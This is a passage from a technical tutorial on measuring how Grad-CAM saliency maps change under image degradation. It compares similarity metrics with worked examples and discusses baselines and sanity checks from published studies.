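If the degraded image is also rotated, flipped or shifted, its map has to go back to the original position before the comparison. For a geometric transformation $g$, an image $x$ and a classifier $f$ with map $\Phi(f,x)$, Daroya and colleagues compare

$$\Phi(f,x)\quad\text{with}\quad g^{-1}\big(\Phi(f,g(x))\big)$$

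where $g^{-1}$ undoes the transformation. Without this step, a perfectly consistent method can look completely inconsistent. If a row of the clean map is (4, 2, 0), a mirrored photograph should give (0, 2, 4), and the PCC between the two rows is −1. After flipping the second row back, it is 1. Changes in blur, brightness or colour leave everything in place and need no such correction.

Crops and rotations also push part of the scene out of the frame. The cells covering that part have no counterpart in the other map, so the comparison should leave them out of both maps. Filling them with zeros would create false disagreement. Small shifts are awkward to undo on coarse maps because they can require interpolating between cells. On VGG's 14 × 14 grid, for example, a shift of 8 pixels is half a cell.

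### Resolution

*AR2* (2025), which trains networks by aligning the maps of clean and corrupted images, describes two steps for visualising a map: enlarging it to the size of the photograph and rescaling its values. Enlarging a VGG map turns 196 numbers into 50,176, and almost any correlation will be significant if they are all treated as separate observations.

Enlargement can also change the score. Copying each cell into a block of equal pixels doesn't change the PCC, but the usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills the gaps with intermediate values. Suppose two maps are each a row of 14 cells, all 0 except for a single 1 away from the ends, and the two 1s are in neighbouring positions. Their PCC is −0.08. Inserting one interpolated value between every two cells makes the peaks overlap slightly and raises the PCC to +0.08.

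The comparison should use the map's native grid. If the reference is finer, as an object mask is, the researcher can average it down to that grid. Zhang and colleagues similarly averaged the saliency maps' pixels within each cell of the 5 × 5 grid that their participants had marked.

### Negative values

Grad-CAM's ReLU step can remove differences between two maps. For example, if three cells are (2, −1, −5) for the clean image and (2, −5, −1) for the blurred one before the step, their PCC is 0.35. Afterwards both maps are (2, 0, 0) and the PCC is 1. This is acceptable if the researcher only wants to compare support for the class, but the score then doesn't reflect evidence against it. In Selvaraju and colleagues' localisation test, removing the ReLU raised the error by 15.3%. That is a good reason to keep the ReLU when locating an object, but a weaker reason to keep it when measuring how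 much a map changed.

Researchers also disagree about when to apply the ReLU. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) argues for applying it after summing the weighted activation maps, as Grad-CAM does, because a cell with a positive Shapley value contributes positively to the output. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) reports that this order can suppress useful signals in two architectures with negative activations. It instead applies the ReLU to the activation maps before summing them, then keeps only values above 0.3, the threshold that worked best on the ClickMe maps. Tuning a threshold on one set of human maps tends to inflate the method's score on that set.

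Taking absolute values, another common step, removes the distinction between evidence for and against the class. This can hide large differences between maps, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared each new map with the original. One method they tested was integrated gradients, which multiplies pixel values by gradients averaged along a path from a blank image to the photograph. With absolute values, the rank correlation between the new and original maps stayed high, but with the signs kept, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the pixel values preserves the photograph's outline in the map whatever the network has learned, and taking absolute values leaves mostly that outline.

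Pixel-level methods raise a related problem because they give each pixel three values, one per colour channel. If these are 3, −3 and 0, adding them gives 0, while adding their absolute values gives 6. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine the channels. They tried ten ways and reported the best one for each method and metric.

### Scaling

Most software rescales a map before displaying it. It commonly stretches the values to run from 0 to 1, divides them by the largest absolute value, or divides them by their total so that they add up to 1. None of these changes the PCC as long as the divisor is positive, but they do change many other metrics, and some metrics require a particular scaling. A map divided by its total can be treated as a probability distribution only if no cell is negative.

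Scaling removes the overall strength of the map. A clean map of (0, 8, 2, 0) and a blurred map of (0, 0.8, 0.2, 0) become identical, although the blurred map's values are a tenth as large. Scaling can also enlarge noise, so a nearly blank map whose highest cell is 0.003 gets the same bright red peak as a strong one. Adebayo and colleagues scale their maps to between −1 and 1 and note that this may discard special properties of a method. For example, the values of integrated gradients add up to the model's output before scaling but generally not after. Reporting the largest value or the total alongside the score keeps some of this information.

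### Blank maps

Some maps have no variation to compare. A negative filter weight makes the filter's whole contribution negative or zero, as *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) points out. If the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones in every cell, the ReLU returns a map of zeros. This may be more common when the researcher keeps the class at "Fish" after the prediction has changed, since there may be no region left that supports "Fish". Occlusion maps can be blank because the patches are too small to change the prediction much, as happened when Bansal and colleagues used patches of up to 29 pixels on a tennis ball 84 pixels wide.

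The PCC between maps $a$ and $b$ is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the maps' means. In a blank map every cell equals the mean, so the fraction is 0/0 and has no value. The same is true of any map with one value throughout.

Arras and colleagues treated all-zero Grad-CAM maps as uninformative and discarded those cases. In a study of degraded images, discarding them inflates the average similarity, because a map that goes blank under blur has changed about as much as a map can. It can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose an ordinary model has a mean PCC of 0.70 on 80 blurred images and produces blank maps for another 20, while a corrected model scores 0.72 on the same 80 and 0.30 on the other 20. Without the blank maps, the ordinary model's average is 0.70 and the corrected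 model's is 0.64, although the corrected model did better on both groups. Counting each blank map as a PCC of zero lowers the ordinary model's average to 0.56.

Scoring a blank map as zero is also a convention, since it treats a missing map like an unrelated one. Zero would be too low if the clean map were blank too. It is safest to report the number of blank maps and give the average both with them scored as zero and with them excluded, using the same images for every model.

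### What to state

Other researchers can interpret and repeat a comparison only if its authors state:

- the class each map explains, any contrasting class, and how many predictions changed under degradation;
- whether the map explains the score before the softmax or the probability after it;
- the explanation method, the exact layer and every setting, including random seeds, and whether the authors chose any of these by looking at the scores;
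- any geometric transformation, how they undid it, and which cells they left out;
- the grid on which they computed the score, and how they resized either map to fit it;
- what they did with negative values and colour channels, and any threshold;
- how they scaled the values;
- the number of blank maps for each model and level of degradation, and how they counted them in the average.

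## Choosing a metric for the difference between two maps

The same two maps can score well on one metric and badly on another. A grid of nine cells is small enough to work out every common metric by hand and see why. Take a reference map $Q$ and three maps to compare with it:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&6&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&3&2\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\6&3&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}6&3&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

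Map A marks the same place as the reference but spreads part of its saliency over the neighbouring cells. Map B is the reference moved one cell to the left, and map C is the reference moved one cell to the left and one cell up. All four maps add up to 9, so they do not differ in overall strength. In the formulas, $P$ is the map under test, $n$ is the number of cells, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the cell values divided by their map's total.

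### Absolute and squared error

Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the differences between matching cells, and mean squared error (MSE) averages the squares of those differences:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_i|P_i-Q_i|\qquad\mathrm{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_i(P_i-Q_i)^2$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) are both 0 for identical maps and have no fixed upper limit. MSE squares the differences, which gives a few large ones more weight than many small ones. Map B's MAE is 1.5 times map A's (1.33 against 0.89), but its MSE is almost four times as high (6 against 1.56).

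A blank map can score well on these metrics. Its MSE against the reference is 5, lower than the 6 for map B, which has the right shape but is one cell out of place. MAE and MSE also depend on the units. Multiplying the reference by ten and adding five to every cell gives a map with an MSE of 520, although the two maps would look the same after rescaling to between 0 and 1. Both metrics therefore suit unscaled maps from the same model, where the researcher may want to count a change in strength as part of the difference.

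### Pearson and Spearman correlation

For map A, the products of the deviations from the means add up to 15, and the squared deviations of the two maps add up to 8 and 36, so the PCC formula from the previous section gives $r = 15/\sqrt{8\times36} = 0.88$. Map B scores 0.25 and map C −0.25. The map $10Q+5$ has a PCC of exactly 1 with the reference, because subtracting the mean removes the 5 and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 10. This is convenient for Grad-CAM maps, whose values have no fixed unit, but it also means that adding the same saliency to every pixel does not lower the score.

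The PCC is closely related to squared error. If both maps are first standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their MSE is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\left(\frac{P_i-\bar P}{\sigma_P}-\frac{Q_i-\bar Q}{\sigma_Q}\right)^2=2(1-r)$$

Here $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the maps' standard deviations. Both are 2 for map B and the reference, so standardising divides their MSE of 6 by 4, giving 1.5, which equals $2(1-0.25)$.

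Maps without negative cells rarely come anywhere near a PCC of −1. Their lowest possible score occurs when they do not overlap at all, and it equals

$$-\frac{\bar P\,\bar Q}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_Q}$$

For map C this is $-1/(2\times2)=-0.25$, so map C has the worst score its values allow. The score of −0.314 for the blurred Fish photograph could likewise mean that the two maps hardly overlap, not that one is partly the reverse of the other.

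Spearman correlation is the PCC of the cells' ranks, with tied cells sharing their average rank. It also runs from −1 to 1, and it stays the same under any transformation that keeps the cells in order, such as squaring a non-negative map. However, it gives faint cells as much weight as bright ones. Map A scores 0.78, below its PCC of 0.88, mainly because four cells that tie at zero in the reference have a value of 1 in map A, so they rank above its zeros. Maps B and C score 0.34 and −0.28. A Grad-CAM map can have many tied zeros after the ReLU step, so researchers who use Spearman should say how they ranked ties.

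### Overlap

Histogram intersection, usually called similarity or SIM, divides each map by its total and adds up the smaller of the two values in every cell:

$$\mathrm{SIM}=\sum_i\min(p_i,q_i)=1-\frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

SIM is the share of saliency that the two maps have in common, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical maps. Map A shares 3 units with the reference in the centre and 2 in the cell to the right, so its SIM is 5/9, or 0.56. Map B scores 0.33 and map C scores 0. The second form of the equation shows that SIM is absolute error for maps with equal totals. The factor of ten in $10Q+5$ therefore doesn't affect it, but the added five lowers it to 0.74.

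Top-k overlap uses only the $k$ highest cells of each map, $T_k(P)$ and $T_k(Q)$:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap}=\frac{|T_k(P)\cap T_k(Q)|}{k}$$

Top-$k$ overlap also runs from 0 to 1. With $k=2$, map A scores 1, map B scores 0.5 and map C scores 0. Map A gets a perfect score even though four ninths of its saliency lies outside the two highest cells. The choice of $k$ can also cause problems. Top-3 overlap has no definite value here, because seven cells of the reference tie for third place at zero.

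### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) treats the maps as probability distributions and measures the information lost when $P$ stands in for $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The KL divergence is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit. Using natural logarithms, it is $\frac23\ln2+\frac13\ln1.5=0.60$ nats for map A. It is infinite for maps B and C because each has a zero in a cell where the reference does not.

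Software avoids infinite scores by adding a small constant, but the score then depends on the constant. The MIT Saliency Benchmark, a long-running competition in predicting where people look, adds about $2.2\times10^{-16}$ to the values of the map under test. With that constant, map B scores 12.1 nats and map C 35.4. With a constant of 0.01, they score 1.6 and 4.0.

KL also depends on the direction in which it is measured. It is infinite from map A to the reference because map A has some saliency in cells where the reference has none. A symmetric version adds the values for both directions.

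### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of saliency moved times the distance:

$$\mathrm{EMD}=\min_{f_{ij}\ge0}\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}\,d_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_jf_{ij}=p_i,\quad\sum_if_{ij}=q_j$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the amount that moves from cell $i$ to cell $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Four of map A's nine units must move one step, so its EMD is 0.44. The EMD is 1 for map B and 2 for map C. Straight-line distances would give 1.41 for map C. The worst possible score is the longest distance on the grid, which is 4 steps here.

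### Structural similarity

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the maps' averages, and their variation around those averages:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\bar P\bar Q+c_1)\,(2\sigma_{PQ}+c_2)}{(\bar P^2+\bar Q^2+c_1)\,(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\sigma_{PQ}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The best score is 1 and the worst is close to −1. If the whole grid counts as one window and the constants are negligible, map A scores 0.68. Maps B and C score 0.25 and −0.25, the same as their PCCs, because their means and standard deviations match the reference's.

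Software normally computes SSIM in many small windows and averages the results. Where both maps are blank, the formula reduces to $c_1c_2/c_1c_2=1$, so a large shared background raises the average however much the highlighted region changes. This may have affected one of Adebayo and colleagues' results. As they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed in the same high group as Guided Backpropagation's, although they found that, of the two, only Grad-CAM's maps responded to the new weights. SSIM can also count noise as a change in structure.

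### Where the metrics disagree

| Metric | Best to worst | A (spread) | B (moved left) | C (moved left and up) | $10Q+5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0 to ∞ | 0.89 | 1.33 | 2 | 14 |
| MSE | 0 to ∞ | 1.56 | 6 | 10 | 520 |
| PCC | 1 to −1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Spearman | 1 to −1 | 0.78 | 0.34 | −0.28 | 1 |
| SIM | 1 to 0 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.74 |
| KL from the reference, in nats | 0 to ∞ | 0.60 | ∞ | ∞ | 0.30 |
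| EMD, in steps | 0 to 4 | 0.44 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| SSIM, one window | 1 to −1 | 0.68 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.03 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 to 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Every metric ranks A ahead of B and B ahead of C, except that KL needs smoothing to separate B from C. The metrics disagree about a fourth map, which is the reference moved up by one row. Like map B, it is one step from the reference and has an EMD of 1. On every other metric in the table, it scores as badly as map C because its high cells no longer overlap the reference's. Without overlap, those metrics give the same score whether the highlighted region has moved by one cell or across the whole picture. This can matter a good deal for a small object, since one cell of a VGG map is only 16 pixels wide.

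EMD has a different weakness when the reference has several high regions. Suppose the reference has equal values in the top left, top right and bottom centre cells. A map with all its saliency in the top left cell covers one of the three and has an EMD of 1.67. A map with all its saliency in the top centre cell covers none of them, but its EMD is lower, at 1.33, because that cell lies between them. The PCC gives the more sensible ranking here, with 0.5 for the first map and −0.25 for the second.

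### Missing saliency, extra saliency and distance

Most of the systematic work on these metrics concerns predicting eye fixations rather than explaining classifiers. In that field, a "saliency model" predicts where people will look in a photograph, and the reference is a map of where they did look. The same metrics can be computed for Grad-CAM maps because they require only two grids of numbers. Advice about which metric is best applies less well to Grad-CAM maps because it depends on what the maps are for.

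*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) analysed eight metrics using 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people. Four of them (PCC, SIM, KL and EMD) compare two maps, and the other four score a map at individual fixation points.

To see how each metric treats false negatives, meaning saliency that the reference has and the other map lacks, they set a random quarter, half or three quarters of the above-average pixels in the reference maps to zero and compared the results with the originals. They expressed the loss as a percentage of the gap between a perfect score and the score of a uniform map.

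| Metric | 25% of pixels removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMD | 2% | 3% | 17% |
| PCC | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| SIM | 33% | 61% | 82% |
| KL | 122% | 270% | 391% |

A map that lacks only a quarter of these pixels scores worse on KL than a map with no information. This is mainly because of the zeros, and adding a small constant to the map can improve its score drastically. EMD hardly changes because the holes are scattered, so saliency has to move only a short distance from neighbouring pixels to fill them. A single hole over the whole fish would increase EMD much more.

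SIM and KL penalize false positives (saliency where the reference has none) less than false negatives. According to Bylinskii and colleagues, the PCC treats both alike, and a low score does not show which of the two caused it. Of the eight metrics, only EMD accounts for how far a false positive lies from the salient areas of the reference. It is also the slowest to compute, and Bylinskii and colleagues shrank their maps to 1/32 of their original size before using it, which left at most 32 cells across. A Grad-CAM map from VGG is 14 cells across, so speed is less of an obstacle there.

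These differences can reverse a comparison. Bylinskii and colleagues tested two simple ways to predict where a group of people would look, using either the fixations of one other person or a blob in the centre of every photograph. On average, the single person did better on PCC (0.53 against 0.38) and slightly better on EMD (3.48 against 3.72, where lower is better). The blob did better on SIM (0.45 against 0.38) and much better on KL (1.24 against 6.19, where lower is also better). One person makes only a few fixations in two seconds, so that map is mostly empty, and SIM and KL penalise missing saliency most heavily.

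Bylinskii and colleagues recommend the PCC or normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) for benchmarks like MIT's, which accept maps of any kind. NSS is the average standardised value of the map at the fixated points. They recommend KL when the maps really are probability distributions. A Grad-CAM map is not a probability distribution, even after it is divided by its total. A zero in it means that a cell did not count towards the class or that the ReLU step removed a negative value, whereas a zero probability means that an outcome is impossible.

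### Why each metric favours a different map

Metrics also differ in which map scores best when the reference is uncertain. Suppose a cell's reference value is 0 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3. Even if we know these probabilities exactly, the best guess depends on the metric. The mean, 1, minimizes expected squared error, and the median, 0, minimizes expected absolute error.

*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017) works out which whole map scores best on each metric. The PCC amounts to a squared distance between standardised maps, so its best map is roughly the average of all the reference maps that could occur, which is smooth. The best map for KL is this same average. SIM amounts to an absolute distance, and its best map is slightly sparser. For NSS, the best map is the probability of a fixation at each pixel, without the blurring that turns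 recorded fixations into a reference map.

They confirmed this with a made-up photograph whose fixation probabilities they had set themselves. They derived five maps from these probabilities, each designed for one or two of seven metrics, and scored all five on 1,000 simulated sets of 100 fixations. Each map scored best on exactly the metrics it was designed for, so no single map was best on all seven, even though all five were derived from the true probabilities.

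Kümmerer and colleagues propose that a prediction model should supply probabilities, from which the benchmark can derive a separate map for each metric. With this change, six real models ranked in the same order on all seven metrics. Grad-CAM doesn't supply probabilities of this kind, so this remedy can't be applied to it. An explanation method with naturally smooth maps may therefore beat one with sparse maps on the PCC and lose to it on SIM, even if neither describes the classifier better. Comparing maps by eye doesn't solve this problem, because in Kümmerer and colleagues' examples, a map's appearance depended more on the metric it was made for than on the model behind it.

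The same reasoning applies to debiased maps. Different sharp photographs can look the same after strong blurring, and each has its own clean map. Zhang and colleagues train their network to minimise the squared error between its map and the clean map. When a blurred image could have several clean maps, this training pushes the network towards something close to their average, which would be broader than any one of them. Such a map should score relatively well on the PCC and less well on SIM.

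### The case for the PCC

Zhang and colleagues score their maps with the PCC because they wanted to go beyond simple differences such as MAE and MSE. They also write that the PCC weights false positives and false negatives fairly, and that it closely matches human perception, which favours compact highlights and the right number of them.

The PCC differs from MSE only in standardising the maps first, which helps when their overall strength is arbitrary. But this also makes it closely related to the error that the debiased network learns to minimise, so a high PCC for a debiased map is not a very independent check on the training.

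The PCC provides fair weighting in a limited sense. Swapping the two maps turns missing cells into extra ones but leaves the PCC unchanged. When the reference stays fixed, however, a missing cell and an extra cell can affect the score differently. Take a reference with two cells at 1 and seven at 0. A map that marks only one of the two cells has a PCC of 0.66, while a map that marks both and adds a third has 0.76. SIM, which is also unchanged by swapping, gives 0.50 and 0.67. The PCC treats the two mistakes more evenly than SIM does, but MSE treats them identically here, with an error of 1/9 for each. For the Fish photograph, we cannot tell from a low PCC whether blur removed the fish from the map or added the man to it.

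### Do the metrics match human judgement?

The claim about perception is based on a crowdsourced study from 2015, in which participants saw a gaze map and two predictions of it and chose the prediction that looked more similar to the gaze map. Bylinskii and colleagues report that the resulting ranking of prediction models was closest to the rankings by NSS, the PCC and SIM, and furthest from those by KL and EMD.

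The same research group repeated the study with a different display. In 2015, the 22 participants saw the maps in the usual heat-map colours, without the photograph. Xia, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, point out that distances between these colours may not match the differences people perceive. In the new version they showed the photograph too, and displayed the maps in shades of grey after histogram equalisation, which spreads the shades evenly so that faint areas become visible. Seven predictions for each of 400 photographs gave 21 pairs per photograph and 8,400 questions, and each of the 16 participants answered every question. In 79.5% of the questions, at least 10 of the 16 chose the same map.

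Xia and colleagues then checked how often each metric preferred the same map as the participants, giving more weight to the questions on which people agreed more. These are the results for 50 of the photographs:

| Metric | Agreement with participants |
|---|---|
| Metric learned from human judgements | 88.8% |
| Shuffled AUC | 71.6% |
| NSS | 57.9% |
| PCC | 55.9% |
| SIM | 50.9% |
| KL (symmetric) | 48.1% |
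| EMD | 47.9% |

The PCC was barely better than guessing, which would give 50%. Shuffled AUC, the best of the existing metrics, is the probability that the map has a higher value at a point where people looked in the map's own photograph than at a point where people looked in a different one.

The result seriously weakens the perceptual argument for the PCC, though it may not defeat it. Equalisation keeps the order of the cells' values but changes the distances between them, and the PCC depends on those distances, so participants were judging something different from what the metric measured. Another possible cause is that 6 of the 21 pairs for each photograph included the average gaze map of the datasets, which was the same for every photograph. Participants usually preferred the other map, whereas marking the centre, where people tend to look, raises a map's PCC. Zhang and colleagues showed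 their participants coloured heat-maps, which is closer to the 2015 display. The evidence that the PCC matches human judgement thus depends on how the maps are displayed, and none of it comes from comparing a classifier's maps.

The learned metric is a neural network that takes a map and its reference as the two channels of one image and returns a similarity score. To train it, Xia and colleagues ran two copies with shared weights on the two maps in each question, and adjusted the weights until the difference in scores matched the balance of the participants' votes. They trained it on 250 photographs and tested it on the 50 in the table. On datasets not used in training, it still beat the best existing metric by at least 8.1 percentage points. Its training data were all gaze maps and predictions of them, so anyone using it to score Grad-CAM maps would need to check it against new human judgements.

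Participants in the 2018 study said they looked at the overlap of the most and least salient regions, the compactness of the highlights, and the number and shape of the regions. When these weren't enough to decide, they checked which map picked out the objects in the photograph. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study gave similar reasons when they rated how well a map represented the image's label, objecting to highlights that were too wide, too narrow or on the wrong object. No standard formula covers all of these considerations, and the last, whether the highlights fall on the right object, concerns plausibility.

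### Matching the metric to the purpose

The PCC is a reasonable main metric for measuring how much a degraded image changes a Grad-CAM map, because it ignores arbitrary units and has a fixed range. Researchers should add a second metric when distance, strength or the kind of mistake matters. They should choose both before seeing the scores, because with nine metrics available they could easily find one that favours their preferred model.

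| Purpose | Metric | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a change in the pattern, whatever the map's strength | PCC | Report the maps' totals or largest values as well |
| Measuring a change in strength | MAE or MSE on unscaled maps from the same model | Give a blank map's error for comparison |
| Comparing only the order of the cells | Spearman | State how ties were ranked |
| Distinguishing a small shift from a jump to another object | EMD, alongside the PCC | With several high regions, it can favour a map that lies between them |
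| Reporting how much saliency two maps share | SIM | Differences in blur lower the score even when the location is right |
| Penalising missed regions heavily | KL from the reference | State the smoothing constant |
| Penalising extra regions heavily | KL in the opposite direction | State the smoothing constant |
| Checking the few areas a user will notice first | Top-k overlap | Fix $k$ in advance |
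| Comparing local structure | SSIM | State the window size and constants, and check the effect of shared empty background |
| Scoring a map against clicks or fixation points | NSS or shuffled AUC | The score measures plausibility |
| Finding out how similar two maps look to people | Judgements from people who see the maps as users will | The answer may change with the colours and scaling |

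## Deciding whether a score is high or low

A correlation of 0.6 between two saliency maps can be good or poor. If the clean maps of unrelated photographs correlate at 0.2 on average, and maps from two networks trained separately on the same data correlate at 0.7, then 0.6 is most of the way up the available range. If those figures are 0.55 and 0.95 instead, 0.6 is barely better than what a map of the wrong photograph would score. Researchers therefore need a floor, which is the score of a map that contains little or no information about what this model used in this image, and a ceiling, which is the agreement between maps that differ only by chance. Both depend on the images, the explanation method and the metric, so each study has to measure its own.

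### Floors

The easiest floor to compute uses maps that the researcher already has. The researcher scores each degraded photograph's map against the clean map of a different, randomly chosen photograph, and averages over many such pairs. Keeping the degraded map in the pair preserves any spreading caused by the blur, since that spreading can change a score by itself. Choosing the other photograph from the same class usually gives a stricter floor, because people tend to frame similar objects in similar ways.

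This floor can be high. Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on networks that detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, 2020; published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021). For each method, they averaged the structural similarity (SSIM) of 50 random pairs of maps. The average for Grad-CAM was 0.435 on the pneumothorax images and 0.542 on the pneumonia images.

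Another floor is the score of a blob at the centre of the image, which the researcher compares with every clean map after fixing its width in advance. The average clean map of the dataset, leaving out the image being scored, is harder to beat. Since the average of all plausible references tends to get the highest PCC, this map's score is close to the best that anyone could get without looking at the image. Arun and colleagues built a similar baseline from annotations by averaging the marked regions of their training and validation images into a single mask. On pneumonia, the mask located the disease better than seven of the eight methods. Only XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image, did better.

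The last floor comes from a network with randomised weights. The researcher redraws every weight from the distribution used to initialise training, maps the same photograph for the same class, and scores the result against the trained network's map, preferably over several draws. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports this comparison for a method that searches for a mask of sufficient pixels. Over 100 ImageNet photographs, the average PCC was 0.278. It need not be zero, because the two networks still share the photograph and the architecture. But the regions selected by the two masks hardly overlapped (0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the floor for one metric does not predict the floor for another.

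A score should exceed the highest of these floors. The −0.314 for the Fish photograph at σ = 16 probably exceeds none of them, because most photographs have their subject near the centre and even unrelated maps tend to overlap a little.

### The retraining baseline

The retraining baseline is the agreement between the maps of networks that differ only in their random seed. It requires training the architecture several times on the same data and checking that the networks are about equally accurate. For every clean photograph, each network produces a map of the same class, and the scores of all pairs of maps are averaged. Five networks give ten pairs per photograph.

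The Fish map at σ = 8 had a PCC of 0.814 with the clean map. If the retraining baseline were 0.80, blur would have changed the map about as much as retraining with a new seed does, which most people would consider a small change. If the baseline were 0.98, the same score would indicate a clear deviation.

A score can exceed the retraining baseline. The biased and clean maps come from the same network, so their PCC is 1 when there is no blur. The baseline is closer to a real limit for a debiased map, which comes from a second network. But Zhang and colleagues trained that network to reproduce the clean maps, including any features that arose only from the first network's random seed. A debiased map that scores above the baseline may have reproduced some of those features.

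For each disease, Arun and colleagues measured the baseline with two InceptionV3 networks (a standard CNN) that started from ImageNet weights and were about equally accurate. Agreement between the two networks' maps was highest for XRAI and lowest for SmoothGrad. The table compares these results with two floors from the same study, using average SSIM throughout.

| Method and dataset | Maps of different X-rays | Trained and randomised network | Two trained networks |
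|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.631 | 0.814 | 0.643 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.646 | 0.723 | 0.836 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.314 | 0.565 | 0.176 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.315 | 0.253 | 0.270 |

Only XRAI on pneumonia has a ceiling above both floors. On pneumothorax, retraining the network changed XRAI's maps almost as much as switching to another X-ray, and the original maps were more similar to those from a network with random weights than to those from a retrained one. This is probably because XRAI first cuts the image into segments, whose outlines don't depend on what the network has learned. SmoothGrad did worse, since its maps of one X-ray from two trained networks agreed less than its maps of different X-rays from one network. Where a floor is above the ceiling, no SSIM score is informative.

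Arun and colleagues instead counted this agreement as a pass if the SSIM was above 0.5, because that is the midpoint between 0 and 1. XRAI passed on both datasets. A fixed midpoint seems to be a poor standard, because the table shows that XRAI's maps of different X-rays pass it too. Arun and colleagues also compared the saliency methods with networks trained to mark the disease directly. Two of these networks agreed with each other at an SSIM of 0.976 on pneumothorax and 0.802 on pneumonia. Those networks learned the locations from annotations, so their agreement is hard for a classifier's maps to match.

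The study used only two InceptionV3 networks per disease, so it cannot show how much the baseline would vary with other seeds. A short paper from the same project, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), also found that the maps of two separately trained InceptionV3 networks differed considerably.

More recent studies used more models but retrained a smaller part of each. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained six architectures to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures, ten times each with a new seed and data split each time. The average correlation between Grad-CAM maps was 0.99 for four architectures, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. Even at 0.99, the top 5% of pixels overlapped by only about 0.8, measured as the shared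 area divided by the combined area. Valerio and Ticona (2026), in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, obtained ceilings of 0.950 to 0.983 by splitting 25 trained versions of each classifier into two halves and comparing the halves' maps.

Both studies froze the pretrained layers and trained only a small final part. With Grad-CAM, every version therefore starts from the same activation maps and can differ only in how it weights them. The resulting ceilings are probably much too high for a network retrained throughout, and neither study replicates what Arun and colleagues did. A researcher should retrain as much of the network for the baseline as for the model under study.

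### Randomised weights as a test of the method

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on networks with randomised weights. A network's weights hold everything it learned, so a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised cannot describe what the network learned. For a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, for example, the gradient map is $(w_1,w_2)$, which changes whenever the weights do.

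"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a network's layers cumulatively from the output down, and also one at a time with the rest left as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps responded to the new weights. Guided Backpropagation maps did not, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. A companion test replaces the trained network with one that has memorised randomly shuffled labels. Grad-CAM maps also changed in this test, becoming more fragmented.

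The randomisation test needs a threshold for how much a map must change to pass. Arun and colleagues required the similarity between the original map and the map after full randomisation to fall below the average similarity between maps of different X-rays. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed with a similarity of 0.430 against a threshold of 0.435, and Guided Backpropagation passed with 0.355 against 0.359. These margins are too small to show that either method passes, particularly Guided Backpropagation, for which Adebayo and colleagues found the opposite result.

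LeGrad, an explanation method for transformers, failed more clearly. Valerio and Ticona randomised only the last block of three vision transformers, which changed the predicted class in 4 to 8 of 12 images, but LeGrad's maps still correlated with the originals at 0.938 to 0.958. Maps that change so little when the prediction changes this often explain the prediction poorly, and Valerio and Ticona chose another method for their figures.

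A saliency map that passes a weight-randomization test depends on the network's weights, but it may still describe the network badly. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* (2026) takes a clear fall in SSIM as evidence that its Grad-CAM heat-maps are reliable, which is more than the test shows.

### Why noise lowers a score

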